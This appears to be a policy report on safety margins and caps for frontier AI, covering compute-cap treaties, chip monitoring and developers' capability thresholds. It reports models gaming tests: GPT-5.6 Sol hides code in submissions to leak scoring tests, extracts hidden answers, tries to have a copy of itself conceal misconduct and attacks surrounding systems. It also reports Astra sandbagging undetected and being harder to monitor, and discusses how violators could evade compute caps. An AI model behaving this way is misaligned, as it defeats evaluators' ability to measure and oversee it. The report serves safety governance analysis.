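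This list covers all five errors in the invented example. The reference to past accuracy is especially useful because it suggests how a company could set its margin. The company could compare what its tests of earlier models showed before release with what users managed to do with those models a year later. If the difference was usually about threefold and once reached tenfold, the company could base its margin on that record, and a regulator could check it.

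A signatory must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, by restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and assessing the risks again. It reports the details of its margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. For its most capable models, it normally updates that report at least every six months. The AI Office may therefore have unpublished figures for these margins.

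OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, publicly summarizes how the company complies with the code. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving a figure, but it describes two rules that have a similar effect. It treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because tools and techniques improve. It has also treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

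Under the second rule, the margin shrinks as tests improve. A company with a poor test can rule out very little, so it has to act early, while a better test lets it bring the model closer to the threshold. But the rule's strictness depends on what "rule out" means, and OpenAI leaves that to a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. A company that wants 95% confidence will stop much sooner than one that is satisfied with 60%.

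These rules deal with the first two items on the code's list better than with the third. OpenAI considers whether its safeguards are sufficient for the remaining risk, but it describes no specific allowance for safeguards that prove weaker than expected. It calls its approach to harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, exploratory and has no tiers for it, so there is no threshold from which to subtract a margin.

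No numerical margin appears in the code, OpenAI's framework or Anthropic's current policy. *Responsible Scaling*, an outside proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), tentatively suggests that companies set the threshold for Anthropic's third safety level at a risk 100 times lower than the threshold for the fourth. If a model reached the fourth level at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year before safeguards, it would reach the third at 1 in a million. How much warning this gives depends on how quickly risk rises with capability. The gap is a factor of 100 in effective compute if ten times the compute brings ten times the risk, but only a factor of ten if it brings a hundred times the risk.

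### A test result that varied 24-fold

An otherwise sensible margin can also be too small if the test gives an unreliable measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated in more of its attempts than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret scoring tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

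METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first figure would make the model roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range where it considers the tasks reliable.

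The highest estimate of the time horizon is at least 24 times the lowest, depending on the scoring rule. This difference is in hours, so it can't be compared directly with a sixfold buffer in compute. But if the time horizon rose in proportion to effective compute, it would correspond to at least a 24-fold difference in compute, four times the buffer. If the horizon rose only with the square root of compute, it would correspond to a difference of more than 500-fold.

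Adding a factor of 24 to every margin would be a mistake, because it would stop many harmless models and there is no reason to expect the next failure to be the same size. Testers can repair the loopholes the model exploited, and METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat. The test's result shouldn't determine a cap until the test works.

METR still reached a conclusion about the risk, using other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and that it fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It would have been harder to reach a conclusion by applying OpenAI's second rule to the time horizon alone. The interval with cheating discarded extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years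 of full-time work, and it is hard to rule out much about a model that might complete projects that long.

Some of the other evidence came from OpenAI, the company under assessment, which is a weakness too. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication, and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

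The case also bears on whether errors are independent. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured that such behaviour was easy to see, because it suggested OpenAI would notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. In such a model, low test scores and clean monitoring records could have the same cause, and treating them as separate evidence of safety would make the margin too small.

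### A buffer modelled on banking

Banking regulators have long had to set margins using uncertain estimates. They require banks to fund part of their assets with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first, with more required for riskier assets. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a similar system for AI models that companies use internally. Riskier models would need more testing, more independent audits and tighter restrictions. Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary pilot and gives examples of US agencies that might run it, but says they lack the legal authority to enforce it.

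The main measure is a score called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

score = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, which reflects how many users and other systems it could affect compared with the most widely deployed model.

Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent with C = 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It has broad access to tools and a long memory but can't release software by itself, so A is 0.70 (range 0.55 to 0.85). Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes to a software pipeline that other systems depend on, so R is 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25).

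- Best estimate: 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25
- Cautious estimate: 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10^25

The top risk tier in the example starts at 5 × 10^25, and Mehta uses the cautious estimate, so the model goes into that tier. This amounts to a margin factor of about two. The range for autonomy is wide partly because the company disclosed little about the model's tools. A company can therefore reduce its margin by revealing more, which is the best feature of the proposal. (Mehta does multiply two bad cases together. Combining them as independent errors gives about 5.4 × 10^25, which is still in the top tier.)

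Two further measures can tighten the requirements. Testers have spent 1,680 hours trying to make the model misbehave, but after discounting the hours of evaluators who work for the company or have limited access, only 588 count towards the required 1,000. The model also scores 0.62 for how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, below the minimum of 0.75. As a result, the company must isolate the model from most of its network, suspend the model's access to the software pipeline, and commission an independent evaluation. It can't add users or tools in the meantime, so the buffer works partly as a temporary cap on use.

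All the tier boundaries and minimums are illustrative. Mehta acknowledges that companies would have a reason to choose favourable values for autonomy and reach, as banks have done with assumptions in their own risk models. Bank regulators responded by requiring a bank's own calculation to come to at least 72.5% of a standard one. Mehta proposes standard tables for the two factors, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits. Mehta also acknowledges the objection that the scores are estimates built on other estimates, and could give false assurance by looking more rigorous than they are. Mehta's answer is that a pilot would test and correct them, which is reasonable for a pilot but doesn't yet justify a binding limit.

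Multiplying by reach (R) also causes a problem for a very capable model in complete isolation, whose reach is near zero, because its score is then near zero too. If R were 0.001 for the research agent, its score would be 2.1 × 10^23. Connecting it to the pipeline would then raise the score 150-fold in a day, although the model had not changed. Mehta would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes, and set a minimum R for highly capable models.

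The relative scales are harder to defend, because a margin that protects a fixed safety criterion needs a fixed scale. Mehta considers it an advantage that autonomy and reach are measured against the current industry leaders. But if competitors release more autonomous systems, the research agent's A and its score both fall, even though the agent is as dangerous as before. The most autonomous system always has an A of 1, however autonomous it becomes.

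Reach is also a poor measure of some dangers. It makes sense for the kind of failure Mehta mainly has in mind, where an AI agent might spread errors or sabotage through other companies' systems. But an AI that can help with a biological weapon may be dangerous even if it has only one user.

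## Caps on training compute

The main argument for capping compute is that developers know how much they will use before they train a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would rather limit what models can do, but by the time tests reveal a dangerous ability, the model already exists and may be impossible to contain.

Chips, unlike capabilities, are also physical objects that inspectors can look for. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

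### A draft treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues at MIRI include a full draft treaty in their report. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

| Training run | Rule |
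| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on a finished model | Prohibited |

The treaty caps training compute at 10^24, and runs above 10^22 trigger unusually heavy duties. For a run between the two limits, the developer must show the treaty's technical body all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities, and can exempt some uses, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

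The treaty limits further training of existing models because 50 to 100 of them had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many have public weights that nobody can recall. The limit would still allow typical fine-tuning of a large model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the limit of 10^23 FLOP is 2% of its training compute, while the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues reviewed typically used less than 1%. The approved list, which applies from 10^22 FLOP (0.2%), would prevent more of these improvements, but not those that use the least compute.

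MIRI wants its cap to allow the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. But nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or a model that can do AI research by itself. Current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, since companies say they can't rule out that their models would substantially help a novice with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI therefore concludes that the cap should be far below the compute used to train today's most advanced models.

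The most serious of these problems is that researchers don't know what capabilities a given amount of compute will produce. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, predict how a model's errors in predicting text will fall as compute grows. But they don't predict whether a model could run a laboratory, and they assume that training methods and data stay the same. Researchers therefore can't complete the second of the four steps, estimating the critical level, and without that estimate they have nothing to subtract a margin from. MIRI describes its choice of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that this is too little compute to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins.

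MIRI bases its cap on existing models instead of a critical level. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI doesn't think even the leading models are dangerous yet in the relevant sense. Setting the cap below a level that developers have already passed without disaster is a reasonable substitute, but it works only while methods stay the same. MIRI imagines the treaty taking effect after one to two years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, 10^24 FLOP will by then achieve what 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP achieved when MIRI chose the cap. The cap would then permit models about as good as DeepSeek-R1, and possibly better, from the first day, leaving little or no margin below such models.

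### Other proposed limits

Proposals for international agreements vary widely in where they set the limit on training compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares several, including those of Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, Tolga Bilge, a group led by Robert Trager, and the campaign group PauseAI.

| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Above the threshold |
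| --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 10^21 | International regulation |
| Bilge | 10^23 | Only an international laboratory may train |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10^25 | Nobody may train |
| Trager's group | 10^24 | International regulation |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | International regulation |

The highest threshold at which regulation would begin is 10,000 times the lowest. The lowest, 10^21 operations, would affect hobbyists, because one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, could perform that many in about 12 days. The same chip would need more than 300 years to reach the highest.

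*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes three tiers. Small training runs would be unaffected. Above a "danger threshold", a developer would have to give a regulator positive evidence that the risk is acceptable. Above 10^24 FLOP, only a secure international consortium could train models. Scher and colleagues would make no such general exception for a consortium during their proposed halt. An exception would allow more capable models to be developed with fewer competitors and better security, but the consortium would know no more than anyone else about where the critical level lies.

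Scholefield and colleagues want a "conditional" treaty, under which passing a compute threshold would only trigger audits of the model, the developer's security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. A badly chosen threshold does less damage under this design, because a harmless model can pass the audit and development can continue. But the audits have to be good enough to catch a dangerous model, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI safety institute as saying that current tests can't certify a system as safe.

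Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would keep compute as the limit and use capability tests to adjust it. They don't trust tests to detect every danger, since nobody can write a test for a danger that nobody has thought of. But a broad set of ordinary tests can reveal how efficient training has become. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP, and the best model trained with that much compute scores 70. A year later, another developer scores 70 with a quarter of the compute. The regulator would then divide the cap by four, to 2.5 × 10^24. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. If the tests could be wrong by a factor of two, the new cap would be 1.25 × 10^24. (These figures are invented.)

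This is a practical way to write a cap in effective compute, but regulators learn about a better method only after someone has trained a model with it, so the cap always lags behind the latest discovery. The margin therefore has to cover the largest improvement developers might make between reviews, as well as any error in the tests.

A regulator could also limit the speed of computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^20 operations per second for a cluster (a group of connected chips), which is about 100,000 H100s at full speed. Such a cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, so this speed limit would add little to a cap of 10^24. It would need a year to perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, so the limit might slow down a violation of a much higher cap.

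### How a fixed cap weakens

How long a margin lasts depends on its size and on how fast training methods improve:

years until the margin is gone = log(margin factor) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that methods improve threefold a year, and both MIRI documents cite this figure. MIRI adds, without giving a figure, that more recent data suggest much faster progress, so the table includes a sixfold rate as an illustration. It also includes the margin factors of 60 and 240 from the earlier example of combined errors.

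| Margin factor | Threefold progress a year | Sixfold progress a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 60 | 3.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 240 | 5.0 years | 3.1 years |

At the threefold rate, a regulator who widens the margin to gain time has to cut the cap to a third of its level for every additional year. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A discovery of that size would shrink a tenfold margin to 1.4, and ordinary progress would use up the rest in under four months.

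For this reason, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into faster AI chips. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that otherwise inspectors enforcing the cap would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. The treaty leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If training became three times more efficient each year, about five chips could do the same work after one year, and a single chip after about two and a half. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think a research ban is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

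Developers can also make a model more capable by using more compute when they run it, which a training cap doesn't cover. According to Davidson and colleagues' figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that rates 100 answers and submits the best could score as well on a mathematics test as one trained with over 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone with a single important question might be willing to pay the extra running cost.

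Scher and colleagues would place few limits on running existing models, because monitoring their use would be more intrusive. They also judged, in August 2025, that existing models weren't obviously capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence. They accept that governments must also control how people run any model that can do a large part of AI research by itself. Their proposal therefore depends on governments adopting it before developers train such a model.

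Distillation is another way around the cap. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, and the small model gains some of the larger one's ability with much less compute. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the draft treaty seems not to count the larger model's computation, because it defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters (its internal numbers). With 50 to 100 models above the cap available to distil from, this could be a large omission. Inspectors would see the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP and might recognise that another model wrote it, but nobody would check smaller runs.

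### Whether compute is a good enough guide to risk

Many critics think that compute was a poor measure from the start. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that capability depends heavily on data quality, model design and improvements after the main training. It also argues that risk depends on things other than capability, such as what data the developer used and where people use the model. Cohere expects developers to game a compute threshold, while regulators waste time on harmless large models and overlook dangerous small ones. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them.

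Cohere's comparison of Aya 23 with BLOOM is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems. Aya 23 outperforms BLOOM with 8 billion parameters to BLOOM's 176 billion, but training compute also depends on how much text the developer used. A small model trained on a great deal of text can take as much compute as a large model trained on little. Aya 23 is also newer, so part of its advantage comes from better methods. Better methods are a reason to lower a threshold over time, but they don't show that compute is unrelated to capability among models of the same age.

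Scholefield and colleagues repeat the usual reply to critics, that compute is only an "initial filter". This justifies a threshold that triggers closer examination of a model, but not a cap, because nobody will examine a model that the law has forbidden.

Defenders of a compute cap have to argue that it can work even if compute doesn't rank models by how dangerous they are. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a cap works if training advanced models takes large clusters that governments monitor and if models below the limit remain harmless. If some large models are harmless, the cap restricts them unnecessarily but still protects people. The main problem is dangerous small models, which the cap doesn't cover, and Cohere is right to worry about them.

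The problem is more serious for some dangers than for others. A former US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models but only 10^23 for those trained on biological sequences. A biological model could therefore use ten times the compute of its reporting threshold without exceeding a general cap of 10^24. The draft treaty even encourages AI research for drug discovery, so it would be a poor defence against specialised biological tools. It makes more sense as a defence against superintelligence, which would need the kind of broad ability that has so far grown with compute.

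### Counting operations and finding chips

Scher and colleagues would require owners to keep any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. The draft allows smaller groups to go unmonitored because they would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. An H100 at full speed performs 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers:

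- 16 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second
- 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

Real training runs don't keep chips at full speed. Scher and colleagues get the same answer by assuming 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, and 50% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve half their maximum speed. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the run would take five years. The two-year figure is therefore a sensible assumption about a skilled violator. (Using less precise numbers doesn't help anyone stay under the cap, because the treaty counts every 8-bit operation in full.)

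The same assumptions give the time that larger hidden clusters would need.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding them, according to Scher and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

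The most worrying case is a cluster of 1,000 chips, which would cost about $30 million at the 2025 price and could break the cap in under two weeks. Inspectors might not find it. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the same cluster would need more than three years. A low cap gives better protection if dangerous models need little compute, but it is much harder to enforce. MIRI recognises this conflict and prioritises the low cap. No inspectorate could enforce a cap of 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about a day, but one commenter on MIRI's explanation thinks superintelligence might need only that much.

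Scher and colleagues would look for hidden chips by following sales records and power consumption, interviewing technicians, and protecting whistleblowers. In declared facilities, inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use, and repeat some of the declared work to check that it matches. They could also connect the chips with slow cables, which would let them run finished models but not train new ones, because training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections. Security features built into the chips might eventually replace inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect these to take another two to five years to develop.

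A violator could divide the work among many small clusters instead of building a large one. Sixty-three groups of 16 chips have the same capacity as the worrying cluster of 1,000, and each is small enough to go unmonitored. The treaty forbids connecting them for joint work, but inspectors would have to notice the connection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the tactic to splitting bank deposits to stay below the reporting threshold. It cites research on training with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. Such methods may not be good enough to train the world's leading models, but exceeding 10^24 FLOP doesn't require matching those models.

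*The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which the draft treaty already does, or allowing them fewer chips. Internet providers could look for unusual data traffic, though a competent violator might disguise it, and intelligence agencies could search for the people involved. Mueller takes the most sceptical view in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, arguing that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. That goes too far while so few factories make advanced chips. But if distributed training keeps improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect large training runs.

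### How more chips shorten an agreement

Even if a treaty stopped all progress in training methods, new chips would make violations quicker. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for a pause in AI research between two rival countries. The model has no FLOP cap, but a treaty with one would face the same problem.

One country starts six months behind the other and makes 81% of its initial progress by picking up the leader's methods. If both pause and the follower secretly resumes, it catches up in 12 months. This takes longer than six months because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. During the pause, both countries keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that begins a year into the pause therefore catches up in 8.6 months, and one that begins after two years needs only 5.7. The longer the pause lasts,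 the less time the leader has to discover a violation and respond, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

Gan then asks when cheating would pay. Each country values cooperation at 2.5, an undetected advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the pause ends and the race resumes. With a probability p of being caught, a country has no reason to cheat if

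p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 0.32. To maintain that probability as the available time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, its gain from cooperating. In Gan's baseline, the cost reaches that amount when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation pays |
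| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so 18.9 months isn't a forecast. The result is also sensitive to the assumed risks of catastrophe. When Gan replaces them with the much higher risks from the scenario behind the model, cooperation is worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than resume its own research, and the follower knows this.

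A 32% chance of detection would also be far too low for the treaty that Scher and colleagues have in mind. It may be enough to deter a calculating government, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and the treaty is meant to prevent even one superintelligence. By Gan's formula, reducing a cheater's chance of success to 10% takes six times as much monitoring. This would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Governments would accept that only if they valued avoiding a catastrophe much more highly than Gan assumes.

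They could also slow the growth in compute. The draft treaty lets its governing council limit how many AI chips factories produce each year, while leaving enough to replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses. In Gan's model, if the follower's research capacity stopped growing, the time it needs to catch up would stop shrinking during the pause, and monitoring would not have to become more expensive.

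## Caps on capability in developers' own rules

The limits AI companies set for themselves are mostly based on what a model can do, so they can cover dangerous small models that a compute cap misses. But each company usually writes the rule, runs the tests and judges the results itself.

### From threat model to decision

OpenAI's main safety policy is a good example of how such a rule works. The process in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five steps:

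1. OpenAI writes a threat model, which is an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. Harm is severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if it costs hundreds of billions of dollars.
2. It describes the abilities that would make this harm significantly more likely. These descriptions are the capability thresholds, and each area of danger has two, called High and Critical.
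3. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests. For automated tests, it chooses scores in advance that suggest the model may have reached a threshold.
4. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can ask for more evidence first, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.
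5. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

The scores in step three work as early warnings. A model that scores above any of them gets a closer look, and the group may still conclude that it is below the threshold. Setting a warning score too high is the more dangerous mistake, because a model that scores below them all may get no further examination. OpenAI doesn't require a minimum distance between the warning score and the score it would expect from a dangerous model, so the margin could be large on one test and zero on another.

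OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. Still, the person responsible for the company's commercial success normally makes the final choice about a delay.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon after the policy, finds the new structure more sensible than the old one. But it objects that OpenAI generally doesn't specify how confident it must be in its safeguards, so the policy "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without stating a risk tolerance, and two executives could apply those words to the same model and reach opposite decisions.

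### When a threshold acts as a cap

What OpenAI has to stop depends on which threshold a model reaches.

| Area | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
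| Self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

At the High level, OpenAI can continue training but must protect the model's weights from theft. It can't release a model that is High in biology or cybersecurity until it has safeguards against misuse. For self-improvement, the only specific requirement at this level is better security.

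Under the policy OpenAI published in April 2025, it must have sufficient safeguards at the Critical level even during development. It must also "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security a Critical model needs. When the policy was published, OpenAI had specified them only for High models.

A threshold is a gate if the developer may pass it once certain safeguards are in place. A rule with the same wording becomes a cap when those safeguards don't exist. A company with well-tested filters against hacking requests might pass a cybersecurity threshold in a few days, but a company that doesn't know how to control a model that can design new pathogens would have to stop until someone worked out how. OpenAI's Critical threshold was therefore a cap when the company adopted it, but OpenAI could lift it by writing a standard and meeting it.

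Other companies' policies differ in what they require the company to halt. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found that the policies of Amazon, xAI and the South Korean company Naver had conditions for halting deployment but not development. These companies could continue to train a dangerous model and use it as evidence for their next one. Magic and NVIDIA had conditions for halting development only. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, which is a cap in the full sense.

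The version of Google DeepMind's rules that METR compared had both kinds of condition. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. A threshold defined this way has no built-in margin, because a model just below it may lack only one necessary ability. Any margin has to come from testing early and acting before the model reaches the threshold.

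Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR also counted as having both conditions, had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, and the higher one if it could substantially help a state weapons programme. Reaching the lower threshold is a warning about the higher one. OpenAI uses its High threshold for self-improvement in the same way, since it wants to have made significant progress on the safeguards for Critical models by the time a model reaches it. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, and its current policy relies on regular risk reports and has no numerical warning level.

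### Writing a margin into a test score

A company can build a margin into a test by acting when a model scores well below what it would expect from a dangerous one. Magic, which develops coding models, set deliberately low thresholds on ordinary benchmarks. These benchmarks are easy to run but measure danger only roughly, and the low thresholds make up for that. Magic also promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous abilities before deploying its most advanced models.

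METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the leaders. A company using it assumes that its model is safe to develop as long as the model scores substantially below both human experts and the leading models of early 2024, and the company has not specially trained it on biological or chemical data. If the model exceeds any of the chosen scores, the company must adopt more thorough tests and stronger safeguards.

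METR leaves the scores blank, but it lists results that a company could use to choose them. On BioLP-Bench, a test about biological laboratory protocols, experts average 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scores 33% and the earlier GPT-4o scores 20%. Suppose a company expects a dangerous model to match the experts and sets its warning score at 15%. The margin is

38.4 − 15 = 23.4 percentage points

o1 scored 13 points higher than GPT-4o, and two improvements of that size would exceed the margin, so the company would have to finish its better tests and safeguards before the second. The company could also be wrong that danger begins at expert level.

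Under the template, companies publish both the warning score and their best estimate of how a dangerous model would score. Anyone could then calculate the margin between the two, which nobody can do with OpenAI's policy.

Companies whose models have exceeded the warning scores repeat their tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. Before continuing to train a leading model, they write a safety case stating how much further they can go without reaching a dangerous ability they aren't prepared for. An outside organisation must approve the safety case, and the companies must stop at the approved limit. This process caps capability one step at a time and is stricter than OpenAI's, which doesn't require outside approval.

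The joint framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line as the limit. The distance between them is the safety margin. How much time this margin gives a developer depends on how quickly its models improve. OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much, because its High and Critical levels for cybersecurity also mark two stages of the same danger.

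### The GPT-6 Astra case

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later, it could no longer rule out that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical. In July, agents running on a different OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI was therefore responding to a serious incident and a new level of capability at almost the same time, and it imposed some of its restrictions because of the incident.

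OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI said it based its conclusion on internal tests and expert assessments, but it published no scores.

This was less than the complete halt described in the policy. OpenAI could reply that the halt applies to models that have reached the Critical level, and it didn't yet know whether Astra had. But OpenAI had previously treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Applying that practice strictly here would have required it to stop all development of Astra until it had specified the safeguards for a Critical model.

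On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described wider restrictions. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards. A significant number of other Astra workloads were also waiting for more secure systems. These measures limited development itself, but OpenAI linked them to its security work rather than to a test score. OpenAI disclosed a good deal about the new controls but very little evidence of how well they worked.

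OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company classified Astra as Critical and published some of its evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks.
- Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
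- In expert-led tests, Astra took control of a computer through a well-protected browser after the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had other protections for cases where the model didn't refuse. OpenAI also gave both models nearly impossible hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

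The last result is encouraging but hard to interpret. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra could also underperform in tests without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found the model better aligned overall, but a model with this ability could in principle behave well only when it recognises a test. Its clean record is therefore weaker evidence than the same record from a less capable model.

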